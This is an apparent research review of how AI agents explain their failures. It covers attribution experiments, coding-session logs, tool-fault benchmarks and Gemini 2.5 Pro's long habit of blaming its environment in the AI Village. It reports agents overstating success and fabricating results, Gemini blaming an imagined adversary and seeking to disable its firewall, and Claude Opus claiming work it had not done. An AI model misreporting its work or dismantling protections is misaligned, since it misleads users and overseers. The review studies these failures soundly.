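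After each round, the players rate their own share of the responsibility from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own). They rate their share of the credit if they won points and of the blame if they lost them. Average credit minus average blame is a measure of self-serving bias. For example, a player who on average claims 54% of the credit but accepts 46% of the blame has a bias of 0.08.

The average bias was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. But the agents varied less than people did, so the two biases were nearly equal when measured in standard deviations, at 0.48 for people and 0.43 for the agents.

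The agents answered 0.5 in 74% of rounds and never chose 1, while people used the whole scale. An answer of 0.5 is hard to interpret because whether the predator attacks depends partly on chance, but players can divide the blame only between themselves and their partner. A player who thinks the attack was just bad luck can't say so, and may choose the midpoint because neither player seems at fault.

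Among people, the bias came mostly from the partner who had made the safer choice, while among agents it came from the riskier partner. The safer person claimed 47% of the credit on average but accepted only 30% of the blame, which is easy to defend because that player had moved the pair away from the predator. Safer agents took about 43% of each, while riskier agents claimed 66% of the credit and accepted 57% of the blame. The agents' average bias was smaller than people's but harder to justify, because the riskier agents' choices had raised both the reward and the danger, so they had less reason to treat the two outcomes differently.

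Okada and colleagues tested only one model and gave each agent a short statement of its attitude to risk. The agents answered with only a number, so the experiment can't show how they would have explained an attack in their own words.

### Explaining a mistake after seeing the right answer

Models hardly ever blamed anything external in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The students were 17, 28 and 45, and the models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led it to its choices. Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed the texts or the way the question was set up, three from DeepSeek V4 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

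Not all 603 sessions contained a mistake to explain. In the simplest condition, where the models received no hint about where the texts came from, they matched all three answers correctly in 83 of 219 sessions and made a mistake in the other 136. Even if all four cases of external blame came from sessions with mistakes, the rate among all sessions with mistakes would be at most 3% (4 ÷ 136).

Lee counted external blame by searching for particular word patterns, which could miss the same excuse made in other words. The question also asked about the model's reasoning, so a model could answer it fully by naming the features of the text it had relied on, without blaming either itself or the text.

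Yet a model that called the texts misleading would have been partly right, because Lee used these answers for contradicting stereotypes. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written a casual one about hockey tickets. The task was still possible, since Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly in the simplest condition. But the unusual texts contributed to the other models' mistakes, and an explanation that cites only the model's reasoning omits this. So the low rate of external blame may be partly due to models overlooking real external faults.

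Accepting blame readily did not go with good judgement either. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, and the ones Lee read used the word to criticise the model's own reasoning. In the simplest condition, it was also the least accurate model, with 23% of its matches correct compared with the 33% expected from guessing. It was also the most confident, at 88% on average.

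### Do agents protect their own company?

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) looked for a different self-serving bias, a tendency to overlook faults that began in one's own organisation. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Software planted a defect, such as a missing inspection record, at one of the first five steps. Each agent could report a problem and name the step where it thought the problem began. Depending on the condition, the six steps belonged to one, three or six companies.

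At first, the agents appeared strongly self-protective. In tests with six companies, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini named the correct step in only 6.1% of cases when the defect had begun in their own company, compared with 37.2% when it had begun in another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%.

Arslan traced the gap to the agents' positions in the chain. An agent at the step where the defect begins finds it in the material it has just received, so it naturally suspects an earlier step. To check this, Arslan looked at the single-company condition, where agents had no other company to blame. Among GPT-4.1 Mini agents one step after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect had begun. Accuracy at the same positions was almost the same when the steps belonged to three companies, so company boundaries did not explain the gap.

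Such a gap can arise even if agents have no loyalty to their companies. Suppose there are six companies, defects are equally common at steps 1 to 5, every agent that can see a defect reports it, and every report blames step 1. Reports on defects from an agent's own company would be right only when they came from the agent at step 1, or 20% of the time. Reports on defects from other companies would be right 33% of the time, because defects that begin at step 1 are seen by the most agents at later steps. GPT-4.1 Mini came close to this pattern when the defect was a missing record, blaming step 1 in 95% of cases.

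The software in this experiment inserted the defects into the agents' steps, so the agents hadn't caused them. The result is therefore good evidence against company loyalty as an explanation of these errors, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent would admit its own mistake.

### Why the results differ

The experiments gave models different things to blame and different ways to answer.

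| Experiment | What the model could blame | Had the model done the work? | How it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | Nothing in particular | No | Rated internal factors from 1 to 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Usually a user's request or another agent's instructions | No, it read a record | Chose an internal or external cause |
| Okada and colleagues | Its partner | Yes | Gave its share of the responsibility |
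| Lee | The texts or the question | Yes | Explained in its own words |
| Arslan | Another step in the chain | No, software planted the defect | Named a step |

The models in Lee's study had just seen the correct answers, so they could hardly deny misreading the texts. Li and colleagues tried to remove all such evidence from their records. The same model could therefore blame external causes often in one experiment and almost never in the other.

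The answer format can also make a small bias look large. Suppose a model assigns a 52% probability to unclear instructions having caused a failure when it judges as the actor, and 48% when it judges as the reviewer. If it has to choose one cause, its answer will switch from external to internal, although its estimate has moved by only four points. The 23% to 31% of cases in which only the actor blamed circumstances could therefore reflect many small differences in probability. A graded scale would show the size of these differences. The agents in Okada's experiment used one, and their bias was 3 points out of 100. Free explanations can make a bias look smaller than it is, because a model may give weight to an external cause without mentioning it.

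Models may also be more willing to blame another agent than a person. As actors, Li's six models blamed circumstances in 5% to 45% of the cases with human requests and in 55% to 68% of the cases between agents. But the same models also blamed circumstances more often in the cases between agents when they were reviewers, at 35% to 47% compared with 1% to 20% in the cases with human requests. Either they avoid blaming people even when their own work isn't in question, or the planning agents' instructions really were less clear. The benchmark can't show which, because its two halves use different records. A better test would show models the same record twice, attributing the request once to a person and once to an agent.

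None of the five experiments put a model in the position of the coding agent whose tests timed out, where the model could blame a tool, its own work might be at fault, and it could check logs before deciding.

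## What do agents say about failure in real work?

In the experiments, researchers chose which failures the models had to explain. Logs of real coding sessions show what agents report when a developer is relying on them. SWE-chat is a public collection of such logs, from sessions that developers agreed to share between January and April 2026. Yang and colleagues used it to study how often agents' work reports are wrong, and in what ways.

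### How often are work reports wrong?

Yang and colleagues picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 after exclusions. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another verified the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

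Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were faithful, though. Yang and colleagues tested an automated checker on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its published error rates imply that about one in five was unfaithful.

These figures cover only the claims agents make in their reports. If a tool failed and the agent left that out, the report still counted as faithful as long as everything in it was true. The 37.24% therefore doesn't include external faults that agents missed or kept quiet about.

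### Overstated success and unsupported causes

Yang and colleagues classified the errors in a different sample, made up of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Problem with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
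| Misreported an action, number or test result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Gave an unsupported cause | 25 | 7.4% |
| Stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or program works | 17 | 5.0% |
| Credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded again, which changed nothing, before it found that it was using the wrong copy.

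The agent in that case blamed nobody because it had not noticed a failure. This is the most common kind of false report in the sample, and nobody asks whether the cause was internal or external until somebody finds the problem.

In the case of the silent audio application described earlier, the agent blamed one component without showing that it was at fault. It wrote a replacement that built successfully, but this showed only that the code compiled. Sound returned later, when the audio no longer went through the processing chain at all, which still didn't show which part of the chain had been at fault.

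Another agent had to explain why a tool called Fractor hadn't printed its usual completion message. It said that Fractor doesn't print the message in dry-run mode, which shows planned changes without making them. The user then showed it output from a dry run that contained the message. Yang and colleagues classify the agent's claim as an incorrect rule, but the agent was also attributing a missing result to how the tool works. False external blame can therefore fall into more than one of their categories.

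Yang and colleagues don't count how many of the faulty explanations blamed the environment. If external blame appeared only among the 42 unsupported causes and incorrect rules, it would make up at most 12% of the disputed claims. But the way they collected the claims probably makes external blame look rarer than it is. Users can find out whether a feature works by trying it, but they may have no way to check whether a server was down an hour ago. The sample also includes only errors that the agent admitted, so it would leave out cases where the agent kept blaming the server.

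The sample also can't show how often agents are right to blame something external, because when an agent correctly reports a broken tool, the user has no reason to challenge it and the agent has nothing to admit.

### What developers object to

The disputed claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including those in SWE-chat, and had a language model find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did or said. A second check left 16,118 episodes.

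In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a task worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, and the developer's next message contained an error about a missing database column. The 22.58% is a share of developers' objections, not of reports, so it can't be compared directly with Yang's 37.24%.

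Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers raised fewer objections per message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Part of this growth may come from the increasing use of command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports make up more of the objections (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in code editors). When Tang and colleagues looked at the two kinds of session separately, neither increase was statistically significant.

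Another 11.56% of episodes involved a wrong diagnosis of a technical problem. In one, a developer showed an agent build errors that named particular source files. The agent replied that those files no longer existed in the project and blamed an outdated configuration at Netlify, the hosting service. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files. By then the developer had spent time clearing caches and creating placeholder files instead of fixing the errors in the code.

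The example doesn't show who wrote the faulty files, so the agent may not have been covering for its own mistake. It still attributed the failure to something outside the code, even though the error message named the code. Tang and colleagues found that agents most often made wrong diagnoses because they acted too soon, settling on a plausible explanation before they had looked at enough of the project.

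An agent's wording can also shift the cause of a failure from itself to its environment. In another episode, an agent joined two commands with `&&`, which its version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, doesn't accept. After the error, it wrote that it would run the commands separately because PowerShell does not support `&&`. It could just as accurately have written that it had used the wrong syntax. As with the company letters, a coder would classify the first explanation as external and the second as internal.

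Developers usually had to object before an agent corrected itself. Of the 1,504 episodes with a resolution visible in the log, agents fixed the problem after an objection in 91.49% and without one in 2.99%. These figures understate self-correction because mistakes that agents caught before the developer noticed were not counted as episodes. For badly formed commands, which produce an error message at once, agents corrected themselves without an objection in 20.21% of the resolved episodes.

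In SWE-chat, Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues could trace to a model. Yang's results therefore mostly describe one company's models from early 2026 and may not apply to other or newer models.

### "That test was already failing"

After changing one part of a project, a coding agent often runs all the project's tests. If some fail, the agent may report that the failures are "pre-existing" or "unrelated" to its work. Both descriptions put the cause outside the agent, but they are different claims. A pre-existing failure occurred before the agent changed anything, which the agent can check by running the test on the old code. An unrelated failure is one the agent's changes didn't cause, and timing alone can't establish that. A test that failed before the change because of a missing password may fail afterward because of a bug the agent introduced. A flaky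 test may fail for the first time just after a harmless change.

Such claims can easily be true. Most new test failures at Google involved flaky tests, so a programmer there who called a new failure unrelated to their change would often have been right. An agent that finds failing tests when it starts work should report them, or the developer may later blame its changes. But calling a failure pre-existing lets an agent declare a task finished while tests are failing, and the developer may not look further.

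Neither Yang nor Tang uses a separate category for these claims, so their studies can't show how often agents make them or how often the claims are right. To measure that, researchers would have to collect all such claims, including those no developer disputed, and run the tests on the code before and after the agent's changes. The logs in SWE-chat are poorly suited to this because Yang and colleagues couldn't restore the original working environments from them.

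### Gemini 2.5 Pro's "broken" computer

One of the longest public records of an agent blaming its tools comes from the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals for weeks. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, shares a group chat, and keeps notes that serve as its memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined in April 2025.

That June, the staff told the agents to open online shops and compete to make the most profit. Gemini reported one fault after another, saying that a password manager blocked a sign-up form, a "Publish" button didn't respond, and the wrong program kept opening. On 9 July it published a plea for help, which Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*. Gemini wrote that it was stuck "not due to a lack of strategy or effort" but because of "a fundamentally broken environment". It ruled out two internal causes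 and named an external one, as a participant might on a psychologist's questionnaire.

A staff member looked into the problem the next day and found that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing a tool that gives the position of a button on the screen. This account comes from AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which Gemini wrote and the staff annotated with corrections. The staff noted that Gemini "tends to misclick" and then blames the system, but also that the software connecting it to its command line did have a fault at one point. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on the project, also writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini was convinced for two weeks that it was trapped when it was just misclicking.

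Gemini was also doing better than it thought. It published the plea when its shop had been open for about a week, and added a T-shirt to the shop soon after. The staff's final results, posted on AI Digest, listed four orders and a profit of $22 for Gemini. Gemini had apparently not checked its orders page, and later wrote that it had thought the shop was a "ghost town".

The pattern continued in August 2025, when the agents competed to complete as many games as possible. Most tried between one and five, but Gemini tried about twenty and declared all of them broken, as Tekofsky recalls in Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*. One was an idle game, which progresses without the player doing anything. Gemini did very well at it before concluding that it was broken.

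Later that year, Gemini led other agents in a week-long effort to document 26 supposed bugs, according to *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two independent observers of the project. In December, the project's director told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this completely and wrote in its memory that its elaborate list of named failures consisted of "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

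The change of mind came on day 252 of the project. By day 262, Gemini was writing to the help desk about bugs that kept it from playing in a chess tournament. Pillay (2026) reports in *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* that the staff suggested working around the problems, and that Gemini called the reply "deeply disappointing" and left the tournament to write a history of everyone else's difficulties.

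### The Hostile Environment Manifesto

By June 2026, Gemini was blaming an intelligent adversary as well as faulty software. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming "irrefutable proof" that the adversary was acting against it through the system. In *Saving Gemini*, the AI Village staff say that on 22 June they asked all the other agents to help Gemini, and to stay true to what the agents themselves considered logical and real.

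Gemini was trying to install a program for publishing files anonymously and believed that an adversary was blocking its network. When one of its web searches worked, it concluded that it had found words that got past the adversary's keyword filter, not that the network was fine. This explanation fit both failed and successful searches, so no search could count against the belief.

Gemini's belief in an attack also led it to look for a tool to dismantle its computer's firewall, a harmful repair because the firewall protects the computer from unwanted connections. Several agents urged it to leave the firewall alone. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections Gemini had misread were normal firewall behaviour, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026).

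The other agents suggested two simple tests. Gemini fetched a web page from the command line and simulated installing some software. Both worked, and Gemini wrote that the results disproved its theory of a blockade and retracted its claim of a hostile adversary.

The staff say Gemini recovered in nine minutes. According to the *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* page, which a language model wrote, the whole episode lasted about three hours, and the agents ran their tests roughly an hour after the staff's request. The nine minutes therefore probably cover only the exchange up to Gemini's first admission that things were working.

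A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory and Gemini had gone back to pursuing the project's goals, but it was no better at them than before. It had stopped blaming an adversary, which the tests had disproved, and now blamed another external cause. In the staff's words, "everything is now a bug". The staff still thought that Gemini mostly misclicked and had odd ideas about how to solve technical problems.

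### Were any of the faults real?

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that covers events up to November 2026, describes the same habit. In one recent project, Gemini reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. It also announced twice that all its code repositories had vanished, but it had misread a list. The profile adds that Gemini's difficulties with text input and the browser were real, and that its mistake was blaming the tools before checking them.

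A language model wrote this profile too, and the page carries a warning that it may contain errors. Similar summaries on the same site have been wrong. According to the AI Digest timeline, Gemini never listed a product in the 2025 contest, but Gemini in fact took four orders. The timeline also lists Claude Opus 4 as having finished more than 50 benchmark tests, although Tekofsky found that Opus had claimed this after doing only a fraction of them. Both errors match the agents' own reports, which the model that wrote the summaries may have accepted without checking.

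The staff's accounts confirm the profile's main point, that Gemini blames tools for its own mistakes, at least up to July 2026. They only partly support the profile's statement that the retraction "didn't hold for long". Gemini soon went back to blaming its environment, but the staff found no return to the adversary theory in the first week. The staff also confirm that Gemini's command line had a real fault in 2025. The later problems with text input and the browser are plausible, but the profile is the only evidence for them.

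Another summary, AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, gives the only figure on how often the agents' complaints held up. In September 2025, the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. This suggests that many of the reports were mistaken. Some of the other 52% may have been mistaken too, because an agent that clicks in the wrong place may do so again and "reproduce" the bug. And as the software studies showed, a bug that nobody can reproduce may still be real.

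Tekofsky recalls that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a screen that responded slowly during the chess tournament. The model concluded that a human was pressing the buttons for it and getting tired, so it asked for someone to drink a cup of coffee. It was right that the delay came from outside, but there was no human operator, and a report that blamed one would have misled an engineer looking for the cause.

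On another occasion, after the director had warned that the Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 sensibly asked a human volunteer to try to reproduce some apparent bugs. The volunteer couldn't, because they were Gemini 3's own errors. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 then correctly recorded in its memory that the bugs weren't real, but it credited its own careful testing and left out the director's warning.

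### When agents blame themselves for everything

Gemini 2.5 Pro also blamed itself in extreme terms. When it couldn't stop sending the same message to the group chat, it wrote about a "compulsion" that was "capable of co-opting my conscious attempts at self-correction". In August 2025, users of coding tools shared conversations in which Gemini repeatedly called itself a disgrace after failing to fix a problem. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, described this as a looping bug that the company was working to fix.

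Statements in which agents blame themselves can be as inaccurate as the bug reports. In December 2025, Gemini blamed its own mistakes for every failure it listed, although at least one fault in its tools that year had been real. An agent that consistently blames itself will stop reporting broken tools, but Gemini didn't hold this view long enough for that to happen.

The record doesn't show what Gemini believed when it made either kind of statement. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the reasoning shown on the project's website often treated problems as simple misclicks, while Gemini's chat messages and notes still called them bugs. This could mean Gemini recognised its errors but reported something else. However, they suspect that a second model was summarising the reasoning in its own style, in which case the calm remarks about misclicks may not have been Gemini's.

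False blame can also come from a mistake about how a task works. In Vending-Bench, a test that the company Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. In one run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its stock had arrived before it had, and couldn't fill the machine. It decided the business had failed and declared it closed, but the simulation had no way to close a business and kept charging the daily fee of $2. The agent treated the charges as a crime and tried to report them to the FBI.

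Both agents saw an ordinary event, misunderstood it because of something they already believed, and described it as an attack. The fee had left the account and Gemini's firewall had blocked the connections, so to expose either error, somebody had to question the agent's explanation as well as check that the event had happened.

### What one agent's history can show

Tekofsky calls the events in the AI Village existence proofs, meaning that they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. Gemini's history shows that an agent can blame its environment for its own errors for more than a year, accept a correction, and then start blaming it again. Gemini took more than 358,000 actions on its computer, according to the profile. If only 1% were misclicks, it had over 3,500 occasions to blame the system. Nobody has published a count of how many it blamed on the system or how often it was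 right.

The episodes are not independent, either, because the project runs a single copy of each model, and that copy reads its own notes every day. One early misunderstanding could therefore account for many later complaints. During the shop contest, Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. Tekofsky doesn't know whether a fresh copy of the model would develop the same habit.

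Agreement between agents is also weak evidence that a fault is real, because they may not have found it independently. The agents in the Village read each other's messages, and Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims led others to doubt their own computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw agents stop attempting tasks because they had come to believe the system was broken. By June 2026, a larger group of mostly newer models was helping to correct the same belief, after the staff asked them to say what they thought was true.

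Each agent in the project had a similar computer, and Tekofsky says that the Claude models didn't have breakdowns like Gemini's, so faulty computers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Claude models instead tended to exaggerate what they had achieved. Overstated success is also the most common problem in Yang's sample, in which nearly all the work came from Claude models. A similar sample from Gemini might contain more false blame, so the share of disputed claims that gave unsupported causes, 7.4%, may not be typical of AI agents in general.

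## How accurately do agents tell their own errors from faults around them?

How often an agent is right when it blames its environment for a failure depends on three quantities:

- *b* is the base rate, the share of failures that really have an external cause.
- *h* is the share of those external faults that the agent correctly blames.
- *f* is the share of the agent's own errors that it blames on the environment.

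share of external blame that is correct = *b*·*h* ÷ (*b*·*h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Suppose an agent blames the environment for half of the failures that have an external cause (*h* = 0.5) and for a tenth of those it caused itself (*f* = 0.1). If 20 of its 100 failures have an external cause, it will correctly blame the environment for 10 of them and wrongly blame it for 8 of the other 80, so 10 of its 18 complaints, or 56%, will be right. If 60 of the 100 failures have an external cause, 30 of its 34 complaints, or 88%, will be right.

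The agent tells causes apart equally well in both examples. Its complaints are more often right in the second, but it misses 30 external faults there, compared with 10 in the first. With the same *h* and *f*, 47% of its complaints would be right at the 15.3% base rate that Dong and colleagues found for computer-use agents, and 73% would be right at the rate of roughly 35% suggested by the regrading of SWE-bench Verified.

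Researchers can measure *h* and *f* by deliberately causing failures, either by withholding something the agent needs or by breaking one of its tools.

### Missing evidence or faulty reasoning?

For each question in the two-stage tasks described earlier, Li and colleagues knew which evidence the search step should have supplied, so software could label every case. It labelled a case "external" if any of that evidence was missing. If all the evidence was there, it labelled the case "internal" when the answer was wrong and "correct" when it was right. The models under study then had to diagnose the same cases.

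A model that guessed at random among three labels would be right 33% of the time. A model that always chose the most common label would score 42% on the financial questions, where 483 of the 1,147 test cases were internal failures, and 65% on the database queries, where 672 of the 1,034 cases were correct.

| Model or strategy | Financial questions | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commonest label | 42% | 65% |
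| GLM-4.6 | 43.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 71.2% | 61.4% |

The untrained models did a little better than the simple strategy on the financial questions and far worse on the database queries. When Li and colleagues had the three larger models play both a defensive worker and a critical reviewer in diagnosing each case, their accuracy was still only 34% to 56%.

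The low scores on database queries come partly from mistaking correct answers for failures, not only from confusing internal and external causes. QwQ-32B labelled about 349 of the 1,034 cases correctly. Even if all 349 were among the 672 cases where the answer was correct, it treated at least 323 of those answers, or 48%, as failures.

The trained model, a Qwen3-4B, learned to argue both sides before deciding. Instructing it to reason this way, without training, raised its accuracy to 57.6% on financial questions and 45.8% on database queries. Training it to imitate worked examples written by GPT-5.1 raised these figures to 67.7% and 61.2%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for naming the right cause and giving the right answer, added 3.5 points on the financial questions but almost nothing on the database queries.

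The gain on the financial questions is good evidence that a small model can learn to diagnose these failures better. The gain on database queries is weaker evidence, because the trained model still scored lower than always choosing "correct" would have. It may also have learned how common each label was, since 76% of the database examples in its training set were labeled "correct".

Training also made the model less defensive. On the financial questions, the untrained model blamed missing evidence when acting as the worker but not when acting as the reviewer in 22.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% after training. When Li and colleagues kept the reward for a correct answer but left out the one for naming the right cause, the figure was 16.8%. Rewarding an agent only for good work may therefore do little to improve how it explains its failures.

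A single accuracy figure isn't enough to calculate *h* or *f*. Of the 760 financial cases that weren't correct, 277 had missing evidence, a base rate of 36%. A model that always blamed itself would therefore diagnose 64% of these failures correctly, yet it would never blame the search step, whether or not evidence was missing. Li and colleagues don't break accuracy down by label, so their results don't show whether their models more often blamed the search step falsely or failed to report missing evidence.

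The labels also recorded only one cause for each failure. If evidence was missing, the label was "external" even if the agent had misread the evidence it did receive. An agent that admitted the misreading would be marked wrong, although it had named one of two real causes.

### Noticing a failure is easier than diagnosing it

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models diagnose mistakes that agents made themselves. They collected 1,821 recorded runs of agents playing text adventures, doing simulated household chores and science experiments, shopping online and planning group trips. Two language models marked where the serious mistakes occurred and what caused them, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

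Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, then read the runs. When asked only whether a run contained any failure worth addressing, they were right 94.1% and 94.9% of the time. But the runs averaged 1.7 to 4.2 serious mistakes each, depending on the task, so a model that always said yes would probably have done well too. Each model not only noticed the failure but also found the steps where it happened and identified the mistake in fewer than 30% of runs.

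A correct diagnosis seems to help. In later tests, agents avoided repeating an execution mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model behind them had diagnosed it fully correctly, compared with 37.3% otherwise. Noticing only that the earlier run had failed made no reliable difference.

These results don't show how often the models would blame a tool for such mistakes, since a wrong diagnosis may just name the wrong step or the wrong kind of mistake. But an agent that knows it has failed and can't find its own error has little basis for ruling out an external cause, so it could easily blame its environment wrongly.

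### Tools that return wrong data without an error

Most experiments with known external causes test whether agents notice a broken tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on simulated tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In four-fifths of the full experiment's 1,920 runs, software was set to introduce one fault partway through. A tool could time out, disappear, reject a parameter as if it had been renamed, or return a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

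Another language model then read what the agent wrote after the call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told which runs contained a fault.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 91.3% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked properly | 26.8% |

The agents had enough information to catch some of the wrong values, such as a fuel reading above the tank's capacity or a list that had lost an item since the agent last read it. They missed about 41% of these values.

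The 58.8% probably overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because some agents would have objected to the right value too. If the false alarm rate of 26.8% is the same when the value is wrong, the agents detected only about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)).

The 26.8% figure is the closest these experiments come to a rate of false external blame, but it can include cases where an agent treated a result as a problem and concluded that its own request was wrong. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with a human reader in about 86% of the cases that both examined. The agents were also reacting to a single tool result, not explaining why a whole task had failed.

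Even so, false alarms at this rate would make an agent's warnings hard to use. If one tool result in ten were silently wrong, an agent with these rates would raise about 6 correct alarms and 24 false ones per 100 results, so only about 20% of its warnings would be right.

The 91.3% for error messages doesn't mean that *h* is high either. If someone renames a tool's parameter and the tool rejects the old name, an agent may notice the problem but decide that it had the name wrong all along, blaming itself for a change in the tool.

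An agent can notice a fault and still give an inaccurate final report. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the final answers of four agents across 2,100 runs set up to include a tool fault. The agents recovered and gave the right answer in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, either saying the data was unavailable or giving no result. In 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

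One agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the real total was $48,750. It missed the external fault and presented the task as a success, so its report contains no sign of the fault.

Agents gave a false result in 38.3% of runs where a fault was meant to return partial data, but in only 15.3% of runs where the operating system refused access to a file. In 78.1% of the refused-access runs, they honestly reported failure. The 38.3% is probably too low, because in 101 of the 324 partial-data runs the agent never made the affected call or the fault changed nothing. If all the false results came from the other 223 runs, the rate would be 56%.

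To test whether the tool's response caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues broke the same tool at the same point and changed only what it returned. The agents gave false results in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message saying the data was unavailable. So they were much more likely to miss the fault when the tool returned some data they could use.

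These categories don't capture every missed fault. An agent that worked around a broken tool and got the right answer counts as correct even if it never mentioned the tool. Its user would be satisfied, but nobody would know the tool needed repair.

### Do instructions and extra reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This helped with visible errors and reduced false results from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but false results rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, after agents received partial data. The agent that added up half of the rows could follow this instruction and still report the wrong total, because it had computed it from real data.

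Kraishan tried a more direct instruction, telling two versions of one Claude model to check after every tool call that the result was as expected. This didn't measurably improve detection. A general reminder may have little effect if the agent has no clear expectation to compare the result with.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action, false results rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with standard versions from the same families, the reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to recover.

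Kaynar and colleagues tested the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas the models in each of Kraishan's pairs may have differed in other ways because of their training. Kraishan also counted only what the agents wrote to the user or alongside their tool calls, so a reasoning model that noticed a wrong value and changed its plan without mentioning it would count as having missed the fault. That could explain why the reasoning models seemed to notice less and adapt more.

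### What happens when agents learn which fault they face

When a tool is broken, an agent may fail because it doesn't understand what is wrong or because it can't find a way around the problem. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark designed to separate these possibilities. Its 1,106 tasks contain faults that an agent can overcome, for example by trying again, using another tool or comparing two sources. The best of the twelve models tested completed 51.3% of the tasks, and the worst 21.2%.

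Five models then got another chance after each failure on 200 of the tasks. Ten extra rounds of work raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 52.0% with extra rounds and 84.0% with an explanation.

The faults had lowered the models' scores by about 35 to 50 points compared with the same tasks with working tools, so the explanations recovered most of the loss. This is strong evidence that the agents could often have completed the tasks if they had understood the fault. It doesn't show that they hadn't noticed a problem, because an agent may have already suspected a tool and needed only the details. Tian and colleagues didn't test a vaguer hint, such as a warning that some tool might be faulty.

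One kind of fault makes it especially easy for agents to blame themselves by mistake. In what the benchmark calls an invocation error, the agent makes a correct request, but software between the agent and the tool drops or changes part of it. The resulting error message may look exactly like one caused by a mistake in the agent's own request. The twelve models completed an average of 26% of tasks with these faults, compared with 58% of tasks where a tool returned the right answer in an unexpected format. This gap doesn't show that the agents blamed themselves, since faults in requests may also be harder to work around.

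After the first error, the models most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. Retrying makes sense after a temporary timeout but not when a tool has changed its format. The models that retried most didn't perform consistently better or worse, which fits the view that the right response depends on the cause.

### Continuing with impossible tasks and giving up on possible ones

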